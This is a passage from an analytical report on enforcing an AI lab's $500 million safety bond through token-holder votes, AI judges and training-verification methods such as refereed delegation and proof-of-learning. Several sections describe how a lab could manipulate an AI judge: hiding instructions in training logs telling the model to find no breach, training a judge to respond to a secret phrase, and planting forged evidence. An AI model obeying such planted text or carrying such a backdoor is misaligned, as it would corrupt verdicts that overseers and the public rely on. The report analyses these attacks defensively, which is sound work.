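For Lab A, $\pi$ is $500 million and UMA's $\alpha$ is 0.65, so the stake would have to be about $769 million. The actual figure is far lower. CoinMarketCap's *UMA price* shows the token at $0.2051, close to its lowest price ever, on 4 December 2026. Betmoar's *UMA Disputed Markets Dashboard* showed 19.8 million tokens staked in mid-2026. If that number has not changed much, the comparison looks like this:

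| | Value |
|---|---|
| Stake needed to protect Lab A's bond | $769 million |
| All UMA tokens in circulation | $18.9 million |
| All staked UMA tokens | $4.1 million |
| 65% of the staked tokens, enough to decide a vote | $2.6 million |

The stake would have to be about 190 times larger. An outsider might have to spend more than $2.6 million to gain control, because existing voters might not sell. Someone who held no tokens would have to buy and stake about 37 million, or 40% of those in circulation. That would cost $7.5 million at the current price, and the buying would push the price up. But even at ten times the current price, the tokens would cost $75 million, far less than the $500 million that depends on the verdict.

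The token's price has fallen, but the number of tokens at stake does not seem to have. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* mentions 18 to 20 million tokens taking part in an average vote before the 2023 upgrade. At the token's peak price of $43.37 in February 2021, the same 19.8 million tokens would have been worth about $859 million, enough to meet the condition. An agreement signed that month would have since lost its protection because the price of a cryptocurrency unrelated to AI fell.

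UMA also falls short of the condition because it slashes only voters who disagree with the majority or don't vote. A dishonest majority loses no tokens and collects the honest minority's penalties. UMA relies on the market to punish such an attack, since voters have to wait a week to withdraw their tokens and the price should collapse in that time. A collapse would cost all the voters together at most the $4.1 million they have staked. Lab A could offer them twice that amount and still save more than $490 million.

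The $500 million is also not a firm upper limit on the gain from manipulation, because anyone can open a betting market on whether Lab A will lose its bond. If an attacker could win another $200 million in such bets, the necessary stake would rise to almost $1.1 billion, and Lab A's contract can't limit how much people bet elsewhere. Simultaneous disputes also raise the necessary stake, since the same tokens can't cover every loss. Three labs with bonds like Lab A's would need a combined stake of $2.3 billion if their disputes happened at the same time.

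### The simulation and the trusted reviewer

Most disputes involve much less money. Liu and colleagues tested their design on 3,029 Polymarket questions disputed before June 2026. For each question, they estimated the gain from manipulation as the money that depended on the answer, then compared it with the value of the UMA staked at the time. In 24 cases (0.8%), the stake was too small to secure the vote. They excluded those cases and calculated the cost of getting enough voters to check the other questions.

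In the simulation, checking a question costs each voter an average of $0.20 with the help of AI, $1 for a short human check, or $4 for about 20 minutes of work. For 99% of the questions, the rewards came to no more than about $20, $120 and $480 respectively. The sums are small partly because one or two large stakeholders can often secure a question alone. Nobody has tried the system with real voters, and the costs are assumptions, so the simulation shows only that the rewards could be affordable for ordinary bets.

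Lab A's question is unusually expensive to check, since an inspection might cost $2 million, the figure assumed for the inspection game. In the design by Liu and colleagues, voters share a fixed reward in proportion to their stakes, so each voter's share has to cover the cost of checking. If ten voters with equal stakes each carried out their own inspection, the reward would have to be at least $20 million. They could share one inspection for $2 million, but then they would all rely on the same inspector.

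Even in the cases that pass the test, anyone who believes the token holders' vote was corrupt can put up a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. The reviewer can take the stake of the voters who lied and use it to compensate the people they harmed. The proof that manipulation is unprofitable assumes that somebody appeals every corrupt result in time and that the reviewer always rules correctly.

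The reviewer can't reverse the payout, because Liu and colleagues wanted winning bettors to get their money quickly. In Lab A's case, a corrupt vote would permanently return the $500 million bond to the lab, and the penalty would fall on the voters. Lab A's rule allows three months between the last evidence and the final answer, so its contract could hold the money until the review ended.

A trusted reviewer who can always find the truth could decide every case from the start. Liu and colleagues put a vote first to save the reviewer time. In 54% of the 3,323 past UMA votes they examined, the verdict was that someone had posted an answer too early, a mistake that a crowd can deal with easily. Lab A's agreement might produce one dispute in two years, so a vote would save little time. Under Liu and colleagues' fallback rule, a question can also go directly to the reviewer if it needs more stake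 than the whole system has, as Lab A's would.

### When voters cannot see the evidence

Liu and colleagues assume that voters can establish the right answer from public evidence if they make the effort. Williams and Peterson build the same requirement into their definition of truth, under which an answer is true only if it is common knowledge. They explain this informally as something any user could quickly verify on the web. If users can't verify an answer this way, the correct response is "Invalid", even when the answer is a fact.

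Parts of Lab A's rule would pass this test. Voters could see when Lab A released a model. If the parties published the evaluator's report and the signed training records, voters could also see whether these existed by the required dates. They could not confirm that the hash in the report matched the model on Lab A's servers unless the lab published the model file.

Suppose Lab A used 1.04 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold, but declared 8.3 × 10^25. The auditor missed the difference and signed the records. Lab A then released the model without the biological-misuse test and posted the claim "no breach". An outside researcher estimates that the run used about 10^26 operations, but is far less than two-thirds certain that it exceeded the threshold. The researcher therefore doesn't challenge the claim, and the contract returns the bond.

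If someone did challenge it, voters would be comparing a signed record with an estimate, and under Lab A's rule an estimate can't decide the matter. Honest and lazy voters would both expect "no breach" to win. A lab employee who held tokens and voted "breach" would be right but would still be slashed. The vote would repeat the auditor's mistake, take several days, and create an opportunity for bribery.

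The lack of evidence could also hurt an honest lab. Even if Lab A really had used 8.3 × 10^25 operations, a rival could spend a few million dollars on votes for "breach". Lab A could not prove its figure to the other voters without opening its logs to everyone.

More voters would not help either. In the jury formula that Schuh uses, larger juries are more accurate only if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong. If Lab A's doctored records left each juror with only a 40% chance of being right, a jury of three would reach the correct verdict 35% of the time and a jury of 15 only 21% of the time.

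Accord has a way to show evidence to jurors without publishing it. An operator encrypts the files separately for each juror after the draw, and the jurors check them against a hash on the ledger. That might work for a freelancer's contract, but Lab A would have to send its training logs to anonymous strangers, one of whom might work for a rival, and every appeal would add more jurors. Accord also lets a court admit only jurors with a credential from a named professional body, which a lab would find easier to accept. Qualified inspectors with confidential access to Lab A's records would then decide its case, and the tokens would serve mainly as their deposits.

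## How have token-holder votes performed, and would AI judges do better?

Polymarket has sent its disputed bets to UMA since 2022, so its history is the fullest record of how token-holder votes settle questions about the outside world. Disputes are rare. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) used blockchain records to trace Polymarket's questions through November 2025, and *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did the same up to 1 September 2026. In the table, a request is a question that Polymarket's contracts put to UMA.

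| Count up to | Requests | Claims | Disputes | Disputes per request | Disputes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2025 (Nechepurenko) | 184,148 | 159,447 | 1,604 | 0.87% | 1.01% |
| 1 September 2026 (Jia and colleagues) | 2,340,129 | 2,123,464 | 4,334 | 0.19% | 0.20% |

Disputes nearly tripled between the two counts, but claims increased about thirteenfold, so the dispute rate fell. A low rate does not mean that the answers are right, because these figures do not distinguish a false claim that nobody challenges from a true one. Many of the questions also ask for something anyone can look up, such as the winner of a match.

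More than half of the UMA votes that Liu and colleagues examined were about answers posted too early. Of the other 1,531 votes, 823 ended in "Yes", 640 in "No" and 68 in "Unknown". A dispute about Lab A would probably resemble these 1,531, in which voters had to decide what had happened or what the rule meant. Some of Polymarket's best-known disputes were of this kind.

### Four disputed bets

Polymarket users traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. According to Liu and colleagues, public evidence showed that no qualifying agreement existed. Someone claimed "Yes" anyway, someone else challenged the claim, and the token holders voted "Yes". Press reports at the time attributed about a quarter of the votes to one large holder who used three accounts. Polymarket called the situation "unprecedented" but refused refunds.

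The large holder's quarter of the votes was well short of UMA's 65% threshold, so many others must have voted the same way. Some may have bet on "Yes", and others may have expected "Yes" to win and voted for it to avoid the penalty for being in the minority. Whatever their motives, which can't be determined from the votes alone, the verdict was wrong even though anyone could check the evidence, and most of the evidence about Lab A would be private.

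The second case was a dispute over what counts as a suit. Polymarket asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear one between 22 May and 30 June 2025. The question drew more than $200 million in trading, according to *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026). Zelensky went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called the outfit a suit, while others objected that the pieces did not match or that he wore no tie. Token holders voted "No". Angry traders blamed a small group of powerful voters, and UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied any manipulation.

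A definition written in May might have settled the argument, whereas more evidence would not have, since everyone had seen the same photographs. Lab A's rule defines "release" to prevent this kind of dispute. But nobody can define every word in advance, and with $500 million at stake, both sides would have good reason to search for one that was left undefined.

The third case is the closest parallel to a safety commitment. Polymarket asked whether Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (The Defiant, 2026) reports that the company sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May but disclosed the sale in a filing on 1 June. Traders who bet on "Yes" argued that the rule was about when the sale took place. Polymarket posted a bulletin telling voters that confirmation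 from outside the market's timeframe "does not qualify". The question settled as "No", while the version with a 30 June deadline settled as "Yes" without a dispute.

If Lab A's rule had covered breaches up to 31 December 2027 and required proof by the same date, Lab A could have given customers an untested model in December, announced it in January and recovered its bond. The rule avoids this by accepting evidence until 31 March 2028, though a slow report could still miss that date. Holding the bond for the extra three months would cost Lab A about $6 million if its funds cost 5% a year. That seems a reasonable price for making it less profitable to hide a breach.

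In June 2026 the United States and Iran announced an interim deal to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, which left $345 million of bets on a peace agreement in doubt (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). According to 杨's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*, an agreement counted only if it stated that the military conflict had ended or would stop permanently, and temporary ceasefires did not count. Supporters of "No" pointed out that the strait would reopen for only 60 days and that nobody had signed anything. Supporters of "Yes" cited Pakistan's prime minister, who had called the deal an immediate and permanent end to military operations.

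The two sides relied on different texts. *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт на платформе* (NEWSru.co.il, in Russian, 6 July 2026) noted that the memorandum was temporary because it committed both countries to 60 days of talks towards a final agreement. Searches in December 2026 found no report of the final verdict. The rule for Lab A should name the documents that count. If the evaluator's report gave a failing score but the evaluator's press release praised the model's safety, the rule would have to make clear that only the report counted.

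Trading in the Iran bets also continued during the dispute, so people could bet on how the vote would go, and the gain from manipulating it could keep growing until the dispute ended.

### Voters with money on the result

In May 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* published an analysis of who decides these disputes, which Chepkova (2026) summarises in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets accounted for more than half of the votes. At least 60% of active UMA voters had links to Polymarket accounts. In roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the answer.

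The figures for linked accounts and conflicts are minimums, because a voter can bet from an account that nobody has connected to the voting wallet. They don't show how often those voters changed a result. Having a Polymarket account isn't itself a conflict of interest, and a voter with a small stake might not affect the outcome. But the concentration of votes matters even if every current voter is honest. Someone who wanted to bribe UMA's voters over Lab A's bond would need to approach perhaps a few dozen people, and ten of them could supply most of the votes required.

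One prominent voter, known as Scout, admitted to regularly voting on questions while holding bets on them. UMA.rocks, a group of UMA voters, removed Scout over allegations of market manipulation. Scout defended voting on such questions, telling the *Journal* that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". The argument has some merit, because people who have bet on a question have usually read its rules. In a dispute about an AI lab, the best-informed voters would probably be the lab's employees, investors and rivals, who would also have a stake in the verdict.

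Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the process "messy" and indicated that improvements are coming. In July 2026 traders sued Polymarket over the "No" verdict in the Strategy case. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported that month on what appears to be the same lawsuit, which alleges that Polymarket's way of establishing the truth can be manipulated. Searches in December 2026 found no reply from UMA to the *Journal*'s findings, or from either company to the lawsuit.

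Kalshi, a competitor of Polymarket, has its own staff decide disputes under rules it files with a US regulator. Its customers have to trust the company, but they know who made the decision and whom to sue.

### Approved proposers and changing rules

In August 2025, Polymarket began sending questions to a managed version of UMA's oracle, which can allow only approved addresses to post claims. According to Polymarket's documentation, anyone can post or challenge a claim, but UMA's documentation describes a default list of addresses approved to post them. Nechepurenko could not determine from the blockchain whether the list applied to each past request.

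Challenges became rarer under the managed version, where people disputed 0.3% of first claims, compared with 2.6% and then 0.8% under two earlier versions that handled the same general type of question. Most of the drop came before UMA introduced the list, and the mix of questions may also have changed. In November 2025, 99.9% of first claims on settled requests matched the final answer. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a claim that nobody challenges becomes the final answer.

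The managed version relies on very few reporters. In September 2025 one address posted 66% of the claims, and in November the busiest address posted 45% and the top five together posted 71%. One person may control several addresses, so the true concentration could be higher. Challenges came from a wider group, with 39 addresses making the 64 challenges in November. An approved list of reporters in Lab A's agreement could keep Lab A from posting its own "no breach" claim, but if the list were short, Lab A would also know whom to bribe.

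Polymarket can also clarify a question's rules after people have begun betting. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 official clarifications, which affected 1,350 of 185,550 questions (0.7%). Some questions went through more than one request, so matching clarifications to requests produced 1,711 pairs. In 83% of these pairs, the clarification came after the request opened but before anyone posted a claim. On the newer versions, a request normally opens along with the question, so a clarification then may have arrived days before anybody tried to settle the bet. In 13%, the clarification came after someone had posted a claim, including 51 pairs in which UMA had already settled the request.

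Clarifications can prevent disputes, but they also give their author a great deal of power. Polymarket cannot overrule the token holders, but in the Strategy case it issued a bulletin telling them which of two plausible readings to apply. If Lab A could issue such bulletins, it could declare in January 2028 that a trial with ten customers did not count as a release. The agreement should require both parties to approve any clarification, or name a neutral person to issue clarifications by a deadline before the period that the promise covers.

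If AI could predict disputes from written rules, it could help people fix unclear wording before they sign an agreement. Wen and colleagues gave four language models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket questions, half of which had ended in disputes, and asked them to predict which ones would. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that disputes arise mostly from events and conflicting reports, and less from wording. But the models may also have been poor at spotting bad wording, so the result doesn't show that careful drafting is a waste of time.

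### Could an AI judge settle the dispute?

The kind of AI judge that *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes would have several advantages for Lab A. A language model can read months of training logs for far less than an inspector's fee, and it holds no tokens and has no bets. The parties could also run it privately, without sending the logs to a crowd of strangers, and either side could rerun the same version to check whether it gave the same verdict.

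Wen and colleagues tested how closely AI judges would match UMA's decisions. They gave five language models with web search 259 Polymarket questions that had been disputed and then settled. Each model answered every question three times, and the researchers used its most common answer.

| Model | Answers that matched UMA's | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 232 of 259 | 89.58% |
| Qwen Max | 231 | 89.19% |
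| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 228 | 88.03% |
| GPT-4o | 203 | 78.38% |
| GPT-4o, search version | 185 | 71.43% |

The best models were also consistent. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times on 96% of the questions.

The test treats UMA's verdict as the truth, though, so it measures agreement with UMA rather than accuracy. If a question like the Ukraine minerals bet were among the 259, a model that answered it correctly would be marked wrong. Suppose UMA was wrong on 20 of the questions and each had only two possible answers. UMA would then have been right on 239, or 92%. DeepSeek matched UMA on 232 questions and differed on 27. If all 20 mistakes were among the 232, DeepSeek was right on 212 questions, or 82%. If they were all among the 27, it was right on 252, or 97%. The 89.58% agreement therefore doesn't show whether DeepSeek was more or less accurate than UMA.

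The models' web searches may also have revealed how the votes went or were expected to go. Wen and colleagues told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, but a search engine could still return a later article with the result. Even an earlier page could show the market price, which often reflects how traders expect the vote to go. A model could score well by copying that forecast without judging any evidence.

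### Three models and 1,189 questions

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) used a better source of correct answers. Its 1,189 questions came from Kalshi, whose staff decide the answers by checking events against sources named in advance. The staff can make mistakes too, but token holders with bets did not choose the answers.

For each question, a search engine collected up to ten sources dated no later than a day after the question's resolution date. Three models from different companies then received the same sources: DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and a small OpenAI model (the study's methods description lists GPT-5 Nano, but its results tables list GPT-4o). Each model alone answered between 81% and 82% of the questions correctly. When the models voted independently, with votes weighted by confidence, they answered 83.43% correctly.

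Kota also let the models debate, with each reading the reasoning of the other two before deciding whether to change its answer. This system was right only 76.11% of the time. Kota attributes the drop to confident models talking others out of correct answers, but the study's figures do not support that explanation. The models changed only 88 answers during the debate, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. The debating system got about 80 more questions wrong than an ordinary majority vote, so most of the gap must have existed before the debate started. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against debate.

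It is better evidence about shared errors. If three models that are each right 82% of the time made their mistakes independently, a majority of them would be right about 91% of the time. The majority was actually right 82.93% of the time, because the models tended to fail on the same questions. Llama was also wrong in 77% of the cases that DeepSeek got wrong, so adding more judges of the same sort would not help much.

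Disagreement among the models was still a useful warning:

| How the three models answered | Questions | Majority was right |
|---|---|---|
| All agreed, with high average confidence | 563 | 97.87% |
| All agreed, with lower average confidence | 415 | 75.42% |
| One disagreed | 211 | 57.82% |

Kota suggests letting the models settle only the questions in the top row and sending the rest, slightly more than half, to people. The dividing line between high and low confidence came from the same questions Kota used to measure accuracy, so accuracy on a new set might be lower than 97.87%.

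Accuracy also depended heavily on the subject. The three models' combined vote was right on 93% of sports questions but only 58% of company questions, though there were only 50 company questions. A question about Lab A's conduct would be more like the company questions.

If a judge ruling on Lab A's bond were right 83% of the time, whether or not the lab had kept its promise, it would catch 83% of breaches and condemn 17% of honest labs. The difference of 0.66 is just above the 0.6 that deterrence requires, but an honest lab would lose an average of $85 million per check. At 97.87% accuracy, that loss would fall to about $11 million. These models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones would probably do better on the same questions. A stronger model helps less when the documents it is given are incomplete or false.

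### Missing and planted evidence

In one of Kota's examples, the question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of the television show *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it. All three models answered "No" because he was not on any of the lists of hosts. In another example, the models had only old forecasts of a stock index and concluded that it had never passed the level in question.

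A dishonest lab could exploit a judge that made this mistake. If Lab A omitted the records of an undeclared training run from its submission, the judge would find no sign of a breach and return "no breach". Kota recommends giving models a third option for when the evidence is insufficient, and UMA's experimental bot can already answer that it is too early to tell. Lab A's contract would then need a rule for that answer. Keeping the bond in escrow until the lab supplied the missing records would be better than returning it.

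Kota leaves tests of planted evidence for later work. All three models read the same sources, so one convincing forgery could mislead all of them. If it fooled only two, the disagreement would at least send the question to a person. Planting evidence would be easier for Lab A than for someone trying to influence an ordinary bet, because Lab A would write most of the file itself, while the other forger has to get a false page into search results alongside genuine news.

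Lab A could also practise on the judge. For both sides to accept the judge, the agreement would have to name the exact model and its instructions in advance. If Lab A could run a copy, it could test thousands of versions of its submission and send in the one that got the most favourable verdict. It could also hide text in the logs instructing the model to find no breach. Keeping the judge secret until Lab A had submitted its records would make practising harder, but Lab A would then be staking $500 million on a judge it had never seen. As a compromise, the two sides could agree on a list of ten models and draw three at random after the deadline. But shared errors were common in Kota's test, so a document that fooled one model might well fool the others.

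### Who builds the judge?

Many of the most capable models come from companies that might sign agreements like Lab A's. If Lab A supplied the judge, it could train the model to favour Lab A or to respond to a secret phrase in the documents. A rival that supplied the judge could train it to rule against Lab A, which would cost Lab A $500 million. Tests before signing might reveal a general bias, but they would be unlikely to find a secret phrase.

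A panel with one model from each company wouldn't solve the problem. If Lab A's model always found "no breach" and the rival's always found "breach", the third model would decide every case. That model would have to come from a developer with no interest in the outcome, which may be hard to find because AI companies invest in one another and rent one another's computers.

If the judge were a model that anyone can download, each party could run it on its own machines, so no company could quietly replace it with another version. Two of the three models in Kota's study, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, are of this type, and they did about as well as OpenAI's model. But Lab A could practise on the judge as much as it liked, and whoever trained the model could still have hidden a secret phrase in it.

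Cryptography and secure hardware can address a narrower worry, that whoever runs the judge might change the verdict. Allen and colleagues describe computing systems that issue a certificate proving that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input. With such a certificate, Lab A's contract could confirm that the agreed model returned "no breach" when given the agreed file. The certificate would not show whether the training logs in the file described the actual training run.

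## Can a lab's training and test runs be checked by repeating part of the work?

A checker could test Lab A's training logs by repeating the training they describe. Training is a computation, so the same starting model, data and settings should lead to the same final model. But Lab A's run used 20,000 chips for 120 days, or 57.6 million chip-hours, and a full repeat would cost about $115 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to repeat only a small part of the training.

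Most of these methods rely on checkpoints and hashes. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training, with the weights and whatever else the training program needs to resume from that point. A checkpoint can take up many gigabytes, but its cryptographic hash is a short code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. Lab A can publish the hash to commit itself to the checkpoint without revealing the weights. It can also split the file into pieces, hash each piece, and then hash the hashes together in pairs until one is left. This arrangement, called a Merkle tree, lets the lab reveal one piece later and prove that it belonged to the original file.

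### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Suppose Lab A and a second company both carry out the declared training run, which has 1,048,576 steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of data and the program updates the weights. The two companies start from the same checkpoint but finish with different models, so at least one of them has made a mistake or lied. A referee with an ordinary computer can find out who is wrong through refereed delegation, a method developed by Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum:

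1. Both companies give the referee the hash of their checkpoint from halfway through the run.
2. If the hashes match, the companies first diverged in the second half. If the hashes differ, they diverged in the first half.
3. The referee asks for hashes from the middle of the disputed half, and keeps halving. After 20 rounds, a single step is left. The companies agree on the checkpoint before it and disagree on the one after it.
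4. That step consists of many operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The companies submit hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first operation on which they differ.
5. The referee recomputes that operation and rules against any company whose output is wrong.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method to AI. Neither company would have saved a checkpoint at every step, so each round means repeating some training to recreate the missing ones. With halving, each company would save only one midpoint at a time, and the repeats would add up to an entire second run (a half, plus a quarter, plus an eighth, and so on). *Verde* therefore uses more checkpoints per round. With 100 per round, three rounds are enough for a million steps, and each company repeats only about 1% of the training. Storing the checkpoints would take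 a few terabytes for a model with 8 billion weights. The referee's final operation needs about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model.

The ruling depends on arithmetic, so there are no jurors to bribe. A smart contract could in principle act as the referee, but Ethereum's contracts have no built-in support for the kind of numbers AI models use. Arun and colleagues left that version for later work.

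### An honest party with enough chips

Refereed delegation finds the right answer only if at least one party is honest and can do the whole job. If Lab A and the second company agree on a false result, the referee has no dispute to settle. Few companies have 20,000 chips to spare for four months, and most of those that do are probably Lab A's rivals. A rival has a good reason to expose a breach, and a false accusation would fail because the referee would find the error in the rival's computation. But the rival would need Lab A's data and training methods to repeat the run, and Lab A would be very reluctant to hand them over.

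### Identical arithmetic

Two honest companies can also get different results because computers round numbers. Suppose a chip keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.8, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, so their checkpoints and hashes would not match.

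Arun and colleagues wrote a library of operations called RepOps that fixes the order. This makes the chips slower, as the extra time in their tests shows:

| Model | Chip | Extra time to run the model | Extra time to train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
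| Llama, 8 billion | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning a small part) |

Even a 67% increase in running time would extend Lab A's 120-day run to 200 days, and both companies would have to accept the delay. RepOps also works only when each company uses a single chip, and only with 32-bit numbers, which are more precise than those used in much of modern training.

The problem is closer to being solved for running a finished model. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that standard software on NVIDIA chips already gives identical results if the checker knows the exact setup. This includes the type of chip, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the chip handled together. A program running on ordinary processors reproduced every bit of the results from four types of NVIDIA chip, including a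 complete pass through a 4-billion-parameter model. The lab would have to record only one extra number per pass, whereas an earlier approach that fixed the order of operations reduced a chip's output by about 20%.

The exceptions were a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. A checker could probably repeat Lab A's biological-misuse test exactly. Cankaya's experiments did not cover training, so a checker might not be able to repeat a training run on 20,000 chips exactly.

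### Secret weights and data

In Verde, the referee has the training data and both parties have everything needed to train the model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check in which the weights stay with the company that owns them. The company publishes hashes during training, and a customer later picks some blocks to check, each covering a few layers of the model over a few steps. A program in a sealed part of the company's own hardware repeats those blocks and reports to the customer only whether the results match.

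*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that this adds 11% to 36% to training time and requires 179 to 304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples with a 14-billion-parameter model. Lab A would find this much easier to accept than giving its weights to a rival, but the check is only as trustworthy as the sealed hardware.

### The verifier's dilemma

A smart contract can guarantee that an inspector is paid, but not that the inspector does the work. Suppose the inspector receives $2 million to repeat parts of Lab A's run, and everyone expects labs to be honest. The inspector can report "no fault" without checking, save the cost of the computation, and almost certainly be right. Once labs realise this, they can cheat with little risk of being caught. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) calls this problem the verifier's dilemma, in which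 a system that deters all cheating also leaves inspectors with no reason to check for it.

As in the inspection game, an inspector profits from checking only if the chance of a fault, multiplied by the reward for finding it, exceeds the cost of the check. A fixed fee does not change this, because an inspector who skips the check collects it too. With a $50 million bounty, a $2 million check is worthwhile only when the chance of a fault is above 4%. A full repeat costs $115 million, so the same bounty would not cover it even if a fault were certain. At a 4% chance, the reward for a full repeat would have to be about $2.9 billion.

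Truebit, a system for outsourcing computations from Ethereum, is designed to plant errors so that checkers have something to find even if nobody cheats. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) proposes that about once in a thousand tasks, the system should require the person doing the computation to submit a wrong answer. The system would pay that person for the wrong answer, penalise them for a correct one, and award a jackpot to a checker who spots the error.

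If one task in a thousand contains an error, the jackpot must be more than a thousand times the cost of a check, or over $2 billion for a $2 million inspection. Someone who knew where the planted error was could sell the secret, or claim the jackpot from a second account. A cheat could also pretend that a real error was a planted one. Teutsch and Reitwießner call the lure of these errors the system's "Achilles' heel" and devote much of their design to protecting against it. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) would drop the jackpots and have several people do every task, splitting the reward if they agree. For Lab A, that would mean paying for several training runs.

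Planted errors could work better within a single inspection. Suppose the inspector has to repeat 100 short segments of Lab A's run at $20,000 each, and a third party has secretly altered the final checkpoint in five of them. An inspector who passes an altered segment loses the whole $2 million fee. Skipping a random segment would save $20,000 but carry a 5% chance of losing $2 million, an average loss of $100,000. The inspector must not see Lab A's published hashes before answering, because the altered checkpoints would not match them. The third party must also keep secret which segments it altered.

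### Repeating a sample of the training

Proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, was an early attempt to check a training run without repeating all of it. A lab saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them. The checker repeats the segments in which the weights changed most and accepts the record if the results are close enough to the lab's. Jia and colleagues argued from experiments that forging such a record would take as much computation as training the model.

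Others soon produced forgeries with little computation. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) concluded that nobody could build a provably secure version of proof-of-learning without a better theory of how training works. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed resistance to forgery as an unsolved problem.

A newer method, *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), uses a different test for whether a repeated run is close enough to the original. It compares gradients, the numbers the training program uses to adjust each weight. It first measures how much gradients differ when honest people repeat the same training on different chips, then treats any larger difference as cheating. The company doing the training commits to a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. A random draw then selects 5% of the intervals between checkpoints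 for a committee to repeat.

For a modelled run of a million steps, the committee would open 25 of 500 intervals. Checking would add 14.3% to the computation needed for training, and the checkpoints would need 46 gigabytes of storage. In the tests, the method caught every shortcut, such as skipping data or using less precise numbers, in the intervals it examined. Attackers who kept their changes small enough to escape detection could not make the model give the answers they wanted. A proof-of-learning-style check with evenly spaced checkpoints let every such attack on a 4-billion-parameter model succeed.

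However, the cost figures come from training only 25 million of that model's parameters. The method also assumes that the committee has access to the training data and that most of its members are honest. When Su and colleagues reused limits calibrated on a different dataset, the check rejected up to 1.1% of honest intervals. At that rate, an honest lab would have a 24% chance of at least one false alarm across 25 intervals, so the agreement would need limits calibrated for Lab A's own run.

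Sampling works well against a lie that affects the whole run. Suppose Lab A declares 8.3 × 10^25 operations but used 1.04 × 10^26. A checker who repeats an interval doesn't need to know the utilisation of Lab A's chips, because they can count the operations in each step directly. If Lab A left out a fifth of the steps evenly, each interval of 2,000 declared steps would contain about 2,500, and repeating almost any interval would expose the lie. If Lab A left out all of those steps from one place, the weights would change suddenly there, and the checker could choose to repeat that interval.

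Tampering is harder to detect when it affects fewer intervals. If Lab A tampered with one interval out of 500, a 5% sample would catch it only 5% of the time. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the deterrence condition would then require a bond of $6.7 billion. If Lab A tampered with 50 intervals, the chance of catching it would rise to about 93%.

Lab A could also present a partly trained model as a new one. The agreement could prevent this by requiring the initial weights to be generated from an agreed random number. But repeating the training would not reveal that an undeclared model had written some of the training data.

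### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let Lab A show that it had done a computation correctly without revealing the weights or the data. The lab translates the computation into a very large set of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. Anyone can check the proof in milliseconds to seconds, but producing it takes a great deal of work. Xia and colleagues collected these figures, which come from different chips and are only roughly comparable:

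| What the proof covers | Model size (parameters) | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) | 13 billion | 13 minutes |
| Text generated by the model | 31 billion | 0.019 seconds per token |
| One step of fine-tuning a small add-on to the model | 3 to 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes |
| The main operations in a 512-token test of a finished model | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

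The fine-tuning proofs take about a thousand times as long to generate as the steps take to run, according to their developers. In Xia and colleagues' own measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model, the proofs took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long. Even at the lower figure of a thousand times, proving every step of Lab A's run on the same machines would take about 330 years.

Proving a test result is much more realistic. The company Attestable reports the rate in the second row for a single H100 chip. At that rate, if the biological-misuse test produced 2 million tokens of answers, a proof would take about 10.5 hours. Lab A's model would probably be larger, so the proof would take longer, but the lab needs to do this only once per release.

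*zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses this difference. It proves that a committed model achieves a claimed result on inputs chosen by an auditor, so the computation required does not depend on how long the training took. This would work for the part of Lab A's rule about the score, but it would not establish the number of operations. Allen and colleagues describe a related system, ZkAudit, in which a developer first commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask new questions about either and get proven answers, but the first proof still has to cover the training.

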